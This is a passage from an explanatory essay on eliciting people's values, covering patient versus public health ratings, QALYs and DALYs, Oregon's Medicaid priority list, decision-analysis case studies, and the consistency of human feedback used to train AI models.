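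Patients often rate their condition higher than healthy people do, though the evidence is mixed. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* cites one meta-analysis that found no significant difference and a later, larger one that found a difference.

Suppose patients value life with some chronic illness at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.6. A cure is then worth 0.2 QALYs a year by the patients' values and 0.4 by the public's. A drug that keeps people alive without curing them is worth 0.8 QALYs a year by the patients' values and 0.6 by the public's. The better patients say they are coping, the stronger the case for prolonging their lives and the weaker the case for curing them.

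One explanation for the gap is that healthy people are bad at predicting what living with a disability would be like. Someone who imagines being unable to walk thinks about what they would lose and overlooks what would stay the same, an error psychologists call the focusing illusion. They may also picture the first few weeks instead of the years that follow. The other explanation is that patients adapt. A paralysed cyclist may take up wheelchair sport, get better at using the abilities they still have, choose different goals, or learn to want less.

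Whose rating to use depends on why the ratings differ. If the public has overlooked the good parts of a patient's life, or if the patient has gained new skills, the patient's higher rating is the better guide. But a patient who has learned to expect little may report a good life despite a serious loss, and a health service that relied on such reports would spend less on people because they were stoical. The rating alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

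The usual argument for asking the public is that they pay for the health service and any of them could need it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state* describes how an American expert panel defended this view in 1996. The panel wanted values from people behind a "veil of ignorance", who do not know which illnesses they will have and so cannot favour their own. Patients do have an interest in the result, and *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that they may understate their quality of life to attract funding. This would bias their answers in the opposite direction from adaptation.

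However, the panel wanted "fully informed" members of the community, and most surveys tell respondents too little for that. An EQ-5D interview, for example, describes an illness in five short phrases. Respondents are not behind a veil of ignorance either, since most know that they are well. Of the 874 people whose value sets Schneider and colleagues analysed, only 6 per cent said they had a severe health problem at the time.

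Asking patients has practical limits too. A patient usually values only their own state, so researchers would need patients in a wide range of the 3,125 EQ-5D states, and people in the worst ones may be too ill to take part. Patients still have to imagine full health and being dead.

### Your own life or other people's

In a time trade-off, people say which life they would prefer for themselves, but a health service has to choose between patients. The new UK value set, which favours treatments that lengthen life over those that only improve it, is based on questions about people's own lives. But when researchers ask how the health service should treat people who are dying, many members of the public would put better quality of life ahead of longer life, according to OHE.

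The two answers are compatible, as OHE points out. A person can want every month of life for themselves and still think public money does more good elsewhere. But NICE uses both kinds of answer. It takes its health values from questions about what people want for themselves, and it cited the public's views on fairness when it replaced its special rule for end-of-life treatments with extra weight for severe illness. That change made treatments for dying patients a lower priority, while the new value set makes many of them look more cost-effective.

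Researchers using the person trade-off ask respondents directly about benefits to other people. For example, they might ask how many people a programme would have to protect from a disabling disease to do as much good as saving 100 healthy people from death. If the answer is 700, the disease has a disability weight of 100/700, or about 0.14, on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). Researchers use such weights to calculate disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life that a population loses to disease and early death. According to *Asymmetries of Poverty*, the original weights came from panels of highly educated people who answered person trade-off questions.

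The panels answered two questions about each condition, and the organisers required both answers to imply the same weight. In the first, they chose between giving another year of life to 1,000 healthy people and giving it to N people with the condition. In the second, they chose between giving 1,000 healthy people another year and curing M people of the condition for a year. If the weight is D, a year with the condition is worth 1 − D of a healthy year, so the options are equal in value when N = 1,000/(1 − D) and M = 1,000/D. For a weight of 0.25, N is about 1,333 and M is 4,000.

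Suppose a panel member believes that another year of life is worth as much to a blind person as to anyone else. Their N is 1,000, so D is 0, and no number of cures for blindness can equal the extra year for 1,000 healthy people. To give any value to a cure, they have to say that blind people's lives are worth less. In *The value of DALY life*, Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected that the procedure forced people to take discriminatory positions and that the weights were artefacts of this compromise. According to a published response to their article, the method's designers eventually accepted that the questions were a mistake.

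*An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* explains that since 2010 the disability weights have been meant to measure only loss of health, not loss of welfare. That makes them easier to defend as a measure of disease than as a guide to who should get treatment. Esposito and Hassoun compare two people who each lose 20 years of life, one of whom also lived for ten years with a disability weighted at 0.6. The total burden is 20 DALYs for the first person and 26 for the second, which seems reasonable. But if a treatment could give each of them ten more years without curing the disability, it would count as averting 10 DALYs for the first person and only 4 for the second.

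Nord, Pinto and Richardson (1999) proposed counting each extra year of life as a full year for a chronically ill or disabled person, provided the person prefers it to being dead. They would ask patients about their quality of life and the public about how to distribute care, because each group is best placed to judge that question. The drawback is that there is no longer a single scale. A year with an illness counts as 1 when a drug adds that year to a patient's life, but it must count as less than 1 when another drug cures the illness, or the cure would have no value.

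Answers about other people can also conflict with what everyone wants for themselves. *QALYs, person trade-offs, and the Pareto principle* (Østerdal, 2004) examines how person trade-offs can violate the principle that a change everybody prefers is an improvement. Suppose everyone considers eight healthy years as good as ten years with some illness, but their person trade-offs imply that a year with the illness is worth 0.95 of a healthy year. They would all prefer a treatment that replaces ten years of illness with nine healthy years, but it would lower the score from 9.5 to 9.

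### What an average assumes

A value set averages the answers of people who disagree. To do this, researchers treat the step from being dead to full health as equally large for everyone, an assumption that does not follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem does not determine the weights, so giving everyone's life the same weight is a decision about fairness, which most people would probably accept.

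But using the same scale for everyone doesn't give everyone the same influence. If three people value a state at 0.8, 0.7 and −3, the average is −0.5, so the state counts as worse than being dead in the group's value set, although two of the three disagree. The median is 0.7. The composite time trade-off would record the third answer as −1, which raises the average to 0.17. The scale's lower limit therefore also limits how much one person's strong feelings can affect the average.

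An average also hides how people are divided. Suppose half of a group values a state at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, so the average is 0.5. One drug gives patients an extra year in this state, and another drug at the same price gives them 0.6 of a year in full health. By the average, the second drug is better, but half the group would be better off with the first. If the health service can offer both, it does not need an average to choose between them. (A reward model trained on the choices of many annotators pools their disagreements in a similar way.)

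In the survey by Schneider and colleagues, personal characteristics explained little of this disagreement, so publishing separate value sets for men and women, or for different age groups, would reveal little of it.

### Oregon's priority list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died that December. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, wanted to insure everyone below the poverty line and to pay for it by dropping the least effective treatments. A 1989 law set up an 11-member commission to rank every treatment and left the legislature to decide how far down the list the state would pay (Bodenheimer 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*).

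The commission produced a preliminary list in May 1990. The formula, which a congressional research office set out in a report that Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces, was:

cost / (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Doctors estimated what would happen to patients with and without treatment. The values came from a telephone survey in which 1,001 residents rated six limitations and 23 symptoms from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. For surgery on chronic inflammation of the middle ear, the figures were:

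| Condition after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Limited recreation and trouble learning or remembering | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.241. Over 69 years this comes to 16.6 QALYs, so an operation costing $1,500 costs about $90 per QALY. More than half of the benefit depends on the doctors' estimate that 15 per cent of untreated patients would die. If surgery prevented no deaths and those patients were in perfect health instead, the net benefit would be 0.101 and the cost about $215 per QALY.

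More than a third of the survey responses were inconsistent. On average, people considered permanent stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea almost exactly as bad as a severe burn over large areas of the body. The commission had adapted the survey's symptoms from an existing questionnaire, the Quality of Well-Being Scale. *Social evaluation of health care versus personal evaluation of health status* compared that scale with person trade-offs in Norway and Australia and found that the scale seemed to push health states towards the middle, which would make minor problems look more serious than they are.

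According to *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011), the preliminary list might have led the state to cover tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. Some invented figures show how this can happen. A $50 tooth cap that improves quality of life by 0.1 for five years costs $100 per QALY, and so does a $5,000 operation that gives a dying patient 50 healthy years. A hundred tooth caps then count for as much as one life. The telephone survey asked people only how bad each problem would be for them, so nobody had agreed to that exchange. A person trade-off would have asked about it directly.

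The commission abandoned the formula and, for its 1991 list, sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories. It ranked the categories by their value to society, their value to the patient, and whether basic care should include them. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, which put appendix surgery near the top. The commission used net benefit, still based on the telephone survey, to help assign treatments to categories and to set their initial order within each one.

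The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved treatments by hand. Their staff thought this had affected about a quarter of the list. The congressional researchers found that 53 per cent of the treatments had moved at least 25 places and 24 per cent at least 100. Treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure in people with liver disease, fell from 166th to 606th because many doctors consider the condition untreatable. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 treatments. The manual changes had moved 30 treatments into this group and 30 others out of it.

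The commission had also held 47 public meetings to find out what Oregonians valued. About two-thirds of those who attended worked in health care, and only 5 per cent were on Medicaid.

The plan needed federal approval, which the US health department refused in August 1992 under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department objected that the telephone survey measured stereotypes about disabled people. Oregon's commission had noticed that people considered a problem less severe if they had experienced it. The state replied that the survey had little influence on the ranking. But by the state's own analysis, replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places.

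The department also objected to hand adjustments that favoured quality of life and the ability to function, and to the ranking of liver transplants. Transplants for people with cirrhosis caused by alcohol ranked 690th, while those for other people with cirrhosis ranked 366th and were covered. The commissioners had moved transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis down from 263rd.

Bodenheimer considers the legal grounds somewhat questionable and mentions a suspicion in Oregon that President Bush did not want to defend rationing in an election year. The commission made a new list based on the chances of death or disability with and without treatment. About 85 per cent of the treatments kept almost the same rank, so the survey had probably had little effect on the overall order, and removing it did little to change whose treatments the state would refuse. The federal government, now under President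 Clinton, approved the plan in March 1993, and the plan began the following February.

The argument was still going on in February 2024, when Terdal, a volunteer patient advocate, thanked an Oregon legislative committee for supporting a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

### When one person can decide

Companies can often settle such disagreements without a formula. The executives Spetzler studied could not agree on a risk policy at their first meeting, but their company's president had the authority to choose one. A manager who dislikes the policy can argue against it or leave, and a shareholder can sell. An analyst can therefore show the president how the executives differ instead of averaging their answers.

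A Medicaid patient usually has no other insurer to turn to, and no single official can claim to know what all patients want. In Oregon, the commission ranked the treatments and the legislature decided how far down the list Medicaid would pay. Perry and Hotze think this made refusals of coverage more accountable, because little-known officials had made such decisions before. But the legislators answered to the voters, most of whom were not on Medicaid.

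## Did formal elicitation lead to better decisions?

There is no independent measure of what people value, so nobody can check whether Oregon's priority list or England's value set is correct. Outcomes don't reliably show whether a decision was good either. A project with an 80 per cent chance of gaining $10 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $5 million is a good bet for a large company, yet one in five companies that take such a bet will lose money. Nobody can see what would have happened under the option they turned down.

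Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, distinguishes two ways a decision method can be effective in a chapter of Kugler, Smith and colleagues' *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (2008). A method is weakly effective if informed people prefer the options it leads to, before anyone knows how they turn out. It is strongly effective if its users achieve more of what they want in the long run. A method could be weakly but not strongly effective if people who use it come to believe that a poor option is a good one. Clemen found almost no research that compared the strong effectiveness of decision analysis with that of other methods.

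### What companies report

The best-known figure comes from Eastman Kodak. Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The Value of Decision Analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, estimated from company records that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. Kwit worked at Kodak. For each decision, Clemen and Kwit took the expected value of the option the company chose and subtracted the average expected value of the other options in the analysis.

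Suppose a company compares three product plans with expected values of $30 million, $20 million and −$50 million, and credits the analysis with the difference between the best plan and the average of the two rejected ones. That average is −$15 million, so the credit is $45 million. But if the managers would have chosen the best plan anyway, the analysis added nothing, and if they would have chosen the second best, it added $10 million. Including a fourth, hopeless plan worth −$100 million would raise the credit to about $73 million. Clemen describes a better method, which compares the chosen plan with the one the company would have followed without any analysis, but somebody has to write that plan down beforehand.

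Both versions count forecast profits rather than actual profits. The forecasts come from the same analyses that are being evaluated, and the option with the highest forecast is the most likely to be overestimated.

Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, and *Kodak's Journey to Strategic Renewal* calls it one of the largest firms ever to fail in a digital transformation of its industry. The billion-dollar total could still be right, since the company might have done worse without the analyses. But a total for many separate projects is weak evidence about whether a company got its largest decisions right.

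Strategic Decisions Group, a consultancy, credits decision analysis with helping the oil company Chevron "capture significant value", but gives no figure. Its chief executive, Carl Spetzler, who once questioned the 36 executives about risk, wrote the account with a co-author who had just retired as Chevron's manager of decision analysis. Both know the company's practice well but had reason to think well of it.

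Larger claims have the same weakness. One article in Keefer and colleagues' survey of published applications puts the long-term benefits of the Gas Research Institute's method for choosing research projects in the tens of billions of dollars, and calls that estimate conservative. Another reports benefits of hundreds of millions of dollars for an oil and gas company in the Gulf of Mexico. Published cases are not a representative sample, because people seldom write articles about analyses that the client ignored.

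A fair test would assign projects at random to formal analysis or to the company's usual procedure and compare what they earned. Very few companies have enough projects for this. If profits typically vary by $50 million from one project to the next, and analysis adds $5 million on average, a company would need roughly 1,600 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. Clemen suggests using business games instead, in which teams run simulated firms with different methods and a few days of play represent several years.

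### An airport for Mexico City

In the early 1970s, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works wanted a plan for the capital's airports up to the end of the century. It could enlarge the existing airport at Texcoco, close to the city, or build a new one on farmland at Zumpango, about 25 miles to the north. Two earlier government studies had reached opposite conclusions. Borins, a student of Raiffa's at Harvard, remembers the case as the outstanding example of Raiffa's approach.

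*A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes how analysts compared strategies for which kinds of flight would use which airport at different dates. They judged each strategy on cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and travel time to the airport. Ministry officials supplied probabilities for the results of each strategy, and the analysts questioned these officials to obtain a utility function covering all six measures.

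The analysts then considered what the ministry should do immediately, this time also weighing flexibility and political effects. Developing Zumpango in phases ranked best because it would let the ministry change course if traffic or technology developed unexpectedly. The ministry had previously favoured a rapid move but came to favour the gradual one.

By Clemen's weaker standard this was a success, because the client preferred the new plan to its old one. The stronger standard never applied, because the government did not carry out the plan. The final decision belonged to the president, and the flights stayed at Texcoco. A second airport opened in Zumpango in 2022, but under a different government and for different reasons.

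### Five sites for nuclear waste

The US government had to choose three of five sites to explore for an underground nuclear waste store, intending to build at one of them eventually. In 1984 the Department of Energy ranked the sites with three simple scoring methods. Reviewers criticised two of them for lacking a theoretical basis and the third for not following the profession's procedures. The Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) therefore proposed a full multiattribute utility analysis, and stated in advance that the result alone would not determine the choice.

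Technical specialists estimated what would happen at each site, and four senior managers made the value judgments. The managers judged one expected death among the public to be as bad as $4 million of extra cost, and one among workers as bad as $1 million. They also put dollar values on damage to scenery, wildlife, historic remains and local communities. The utility function was additive and gave every dollar of cost the same weight, so the Department of Energy (1986) could express all the harms up to the time the store closed as equivalent costs.

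| Site and rock | Building and transport ($ million) | Other harms, as equivalent cost ($ million) | Rank with all measures | Rank without costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada (volcanic tuff) | 8,900 | about 150 | 1 | 2 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi (salt) | 9,970 | about 200 | 2 | 4 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas (salt) | 10,620 | about 190 | 3 | 3 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah (salt) | 11,640 | about 300 | 4 | 5 |
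| Hanford, Washington (basalt) | 14,350 | about 140 | 5 | 1 |

The sites differed by billions of dollars in cost but by less than $160 million in everything else, so the managers' other values hardly affected the ranking. Richton would rank above Yucca Mountain only if the value of preventing a public death rose from $4 million to roughly $190 million.

The analysts scored the 100,000 years after closure separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99, because the specialists expected almost no radioactive material to escape. Combining the two periods changed the ranking only if the later one received more than 99 per cent of the weight, which would mean accepting more than 350 cancer deaths before closure to avoid one afterwards. Under pessimistic assumptions about leaks, Yucca Mountain stayed first only if the later period received no more than about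 20 per cent of the weight, the level at which deaths in the two periods count equally.

The department chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, and President Reagan approved them in May 1986, as ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported. The selection included the site that ranked last and left out Richton, which ranked second. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives two reasons. The cost estimates were preliminary, and the official guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations. The guidelines also called for different types of rock, so that a defect in one type would not rule out every site, and Richton and Deaf Smith are both salt.

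The first reason relies on a claim about importance that ignores how much the sites differ, a mistake swing weighting was designed to correct. A small difference in cost may deserve little attention, but Hanford would cost over $4 billion more than Richton. The second reason is stronger, because the analysis scored the sites one at a time and so could not show the value of a varied set, and because the cost of building at Hanford would matter only if the government built there. But exploring a site could itself cost up to $1 billion, according to Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, so exploring Hanford made sense only if there was a fair chance that the cheaper sites would fail.

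The department's 1984 drafts had favoured the same three sites, so the formal analysis changed the justification but not the choice. It also made the justification easier to attack, because anyone could see that Hanford's place depended on leaving out costs. A National Academy of Sciences board that reviewed the work saw the heavy influence of cost as a further sign that such methods should be used to clarify decisions, not to make them.

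With costs removed, the top three sites depended on the weights given to the remaining values. Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford were the top three as long as the period after closure had a weight below 57 per cent. Above that, Richton replaced Hanford. At 57 per cent, one death after closure counts as much as about five before it.

In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle kept the department's ratings of the sites but replaced its managers' values with those of 15 environmental studies students in Washington state, the home of the Hanford site. With the students' values, Richton ranked first for the years before closure, Deaf Smith second and Yucca Mountain third. Some students could not name a cost that would be too high. Only three people answered the questions on each measure, and some of the scales were new, so the study cannot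 establish what the public wanted. But it shows that the department's ranking, which had seemed stable, was stable only for people who weighed costs roughly as its managers did.

In 1987 Congress dropped every site except Yucca Mountain, which had ranked first. Weiner and Quiggle found no methodical analysis behind that decision and attributed it to political feasibility.

### Helping patients clarify their values

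Researchers can run randomised trials of decision analysis in medicine but not in companies, because thousands of patients face the same choice. Clemen cites early trials in which decision analysis affected choices about hepatitis B and an irregular heartbeat, but the researchers did not follow the participants to see whether their health improved.

Later trials have mostly tested whether patients choose in line with their own values. A values clarification method is any exercise that helps people work out what matters to them before they decide, such as listing pros and cons, rating possible outcomes, or building a small additive model. In *Clarifying Values* (2021), Holly Witteman and colleagues reviewed 33 articles on trials of 43 such methods. Compared with no exercise, or with a general invitation to think about one's values, the exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted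 with patients' values by 4 percentage points. Decision regret also fell by a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect.

Exercises based on multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients weight the criteria and see how well each treatment scores, did better than other exercises at matching choices to values. This is the most direct support from randomised trials for the methods in this field, but it has a weakness: researchers usually judge the match using the patient's own ratings. A patient who has just seen a program turn ratings into a recommendation may follow the recommendation, or adjust later ratings to agree with it. Either would improve the match even if the first ratings were poor measures of the patient's values.

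A larger review, the 2024 Cochrane update by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covered patient decision aids, which usually combine information about the treatments with some help in clarifying values. In 21 trials, people who used an aid were 75 per cent more likely than those with usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. Because the choice had to be informed as well, much of that gain may come from the facts in the aid rather than from any questions about values.

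### How much do the weights matter?

If exact weights rarely change the choice, careful elicitation is less useful. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for simple weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared two ways of predicting an outcome from several measures. One used weights fitted statistically to past cases, and the other converted the measures to a common scale and weighted them equally.

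| What was predicted | People's own judgement | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether patients had a neurosis or a psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The numbers are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect. Equal weights predicted the outcome better than human judgement in all three cases, and better than fitted weights in two. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to fit them, particularly when there is little data, and equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't fitted. People still have to choose the right measures and know whether more of each is better or worse.

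The other reason is that students with good grades also tend to have good test scores and good references. Suppose two criteria have equal spread and a correlation of c. One person weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and another weights them equally. The correlation between their total scores is √[(1 + c) / (1.36 + 0.64c)].

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|
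| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.9 | 0.36 |

The two people largely agree, despite their very different weights, when the criteria rise and fall together, but not when the criteria conflict. Criteria often conflict in the decisions people bring to an analyst, because people don't need help to reject an option that is worse in every way. Among the remaining options, the cheaper ones are usually worse in some other respect. For example, Hanford had the highest cost of the five waste sites but the lowest combined total for the other harms before closure.

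Equal weights also depend on the set of options staying the same. In the earlier example of construction projects, they imply that a month is worth $0.83 million with the full list, but only $0.17 million once the most expensive projects are removed. This makes equal weights unsuitable for a client choosing once from a changing shortlist, though they are still acceptable for an admissions office that ranks similar applicants every year.

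Dawes was also predicting things that had a right answer, such as students' grades. If equal weights predict grades better than a professor does, they should replace the professor's judgment. But a patient who cares far more about speech than survival is expressing a preference, and no data on outcomes could show that the two deserve equal weight.

### Good enough to settle the matter

Lawrence Phillips defends decision analysis on other grounds. He argues in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that a model should be "requisite", meaning just good enough in form and content to resolve the problem. The group can stop when further work on the model produces no new ideas and the person responsible no longer feels uneasy about what to do. On this view, the main benefit is the discussion people have to have as they work on the model.

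Phillips's first published case concerned a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70 per cent of the company's revenue, and the board had repeatedly refused over 11 months to change the design. Phillips interviewed the managers and built a decision tree that covered sales, when new technology might threaten the product, when the company's own new technology would be ready, and the risk of a troubled launch for the new design. At the next board meeting, members disputed various probabilities and sums of money, and a portable computer showed the effect of each change. The old design came out ahead only if three of the changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design that day, although its members had not agreed on the numbers.

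In another case, the head of Britain's largest computer company had £200 million to divide between alternatives to mainframe computers. He came back after a group session to try different assumptions in the model, then suddenly told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do. Phillips never learned what the executive decided, and thinks it does not matter.

Critics can answer that it matters a great deal. Relief is a poor sign that a model is complete, because the business students who had listed only half of their objectives also believed they had finished. A group may stop having new ideas because it is tired, the chief executive has made a preference clear, or the people who would object are absent. Phillips's cases come from his own practice, and satisfied clients are weak evidence for the same reason that Kodak's forecasts are.

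The safety case holds up against some of this criticism, because the model let the board see exactly what someone would have to believe to keep the old design, which a conversation without a model might never have revealed. But most clients also get a skilled facilitator, the right people around a table and a day or more to think, and any of these could explain the benefit. To find out what the numbers add, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same facilitator and the same amount of time, and have only half the groups build a model.

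## Does human feedback for AI show the same faults?

Comparing two AI answers is easier than weighing years of life against pain or imagining being dead, but some of the same faults appear. Annotators contradict themselves, their answers depend partly on the format of the question, and they reward features they weren't asked to judge. For other faults, such as loss aversion, there may be no evidence either way.

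### Asking the same question twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their own usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but 12 to 14 per cent of the time when opinion was divided. If someone departs from their usual answer 13 per cent of the time, any two of their answers to the same question will conflict about 23 per cent of the time.

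A larger version, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained models to predict the choices. Models trained on one person's choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable people than for the most stable. For a model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points.

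Some of the changes may have been improvements. Many people relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as the idea of constructed preferences would suggest, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

Evidence about AI answers is thinner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, so its reported accuracy of 73 per cent does not measure how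 well it predicts close calls.

Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two AI answers were gave much the same ratings after a long delay, even with the answers in reverse order. This finding may not carry over to preferences, which depend on what the annotator wants as well as on the texts.

People's general wishes also seem to last. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI models to behave and rated models' answers for a public dataset called PRISM. Two years later, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed 530 of them their old descriptions, and 92 per cent agreed that the description still fitted. This test is easier to pass than the others, because people only had to endorse their own words, not repeat a judgement they couldn't see.

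### Are the answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They place answers on a scale from no attitude to a firm preference, and suggest four checks: repeating a question, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to related questions. None of these checks would reveal that two annotators consistently understand "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive". Finding that out takes interviews or a statistical comparison of groups.

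In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a model's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Typical case | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | Large swings over a greeting or a plain fact | 57% | Leave out or give less weight |
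| Constructed preference | An evasive answer that could also seem balanced | 32% | Ask a better question |
| Fault in the measurement | A high score for an answer that only repeats the prompt | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real but unsettled preference | Moderate swings on a political question | 2% | Use for training |

These shares don't show how common each type is among annotators' answers, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly have preferences about.

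Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 per cent of similar pairs. The prompts in these pairs were similar, but the answers were not identical. Participants saw up to four models' answers to each prompt, so liking one answer better than another may count as inconsistency here.

One test of wording uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. In 17 per cent of 281 comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This is weaker evidence than the lung cancer experiment, because a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

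The researchers also ran their own small survey, with 15 people and two pairs of requests, but its results are suggestive at most. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, though only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Only two participants (about 13 per cent) changed a score by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift.

They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's scores. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority view on each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6 per cent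 appears to add these together, as 28 out of about 150. If so, removing the inconsistent half flips only about 11 per cent.

This measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions, so a person whose scores vary widely within a theme may be answering carelessly or may be distinguishing harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones. The more consistent half also scored requests 13 points higher for harm on average, so removing the other half makes the verdicts stricter. The result shows that verdicts from five annotators depend on who is in the pool, but the people removed may still have had real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

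### Ratings, rankings and prices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of judgement on the same 500 pairs of AI answers. Annotators either scored each answer separately from 1 to 7 or compared the two directly, with the option of calling them equal. The two formats gave different results for 59 per cent of the pairs.

Most of that disagreement involved ties. In 45 per cent of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14 per cent of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced one. The format may not be the only cause, because the people who scored the answers were not necessarily the ones who compared them. Even when everyone made direct comparisons, annotators agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

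Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people in several ways. Each participant talked to four models side by side, then ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent from guessing. It was the one they would pay most for 72 per cent of the time. Participants answered everything in one sitting, so changes of mind over several days cannot explain the mismatches.

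These mismatches resemble the preference reversals in the Las Vegas casino, but those mostly went in one direction. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the ratings, rankings and prices put the four models in the same order on average. Many of the mismatches may therefore come from careless answers or near-ties rather than from the format.

The format also matters when AI models judge answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested models instructed to assess only whether an answer did what the user asked. Assertive, long-winded or flattering answers distorted the models' verdicts more when the models compared two answers than when they scored each one separately.

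### What people say matters and what they reward

Before rating any answers, PRISM participants scored the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100, including factuality (89 on average), safety (81) and creativity (70). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the scores of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models.

Chen and colleagues calculated twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to represent the qualities in the survey. The other five, which included length, formatting and the language of refusals, represented things the survey had not mentioned. The researchers compared answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, so differences in topic or in how generously people rated could not explain the results.

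The features the survey left out were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the features meant to match the survey. People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, but not answers whose text scored higher on it.

So the stated priorities did mean something. The calculated features may have been poor measures, since it is hard to tell from simple properties of a text whether it is factual. People may also recognise a quality they value without knowing which features of the text they are responding to.

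Decision analysts would also point to the survey question, because it asked how important factuality is in general without saying how much the answers would differ in factuality. If all the models write about equally fluently, fluency can have little effect on the ratings, even if a person values it highly.

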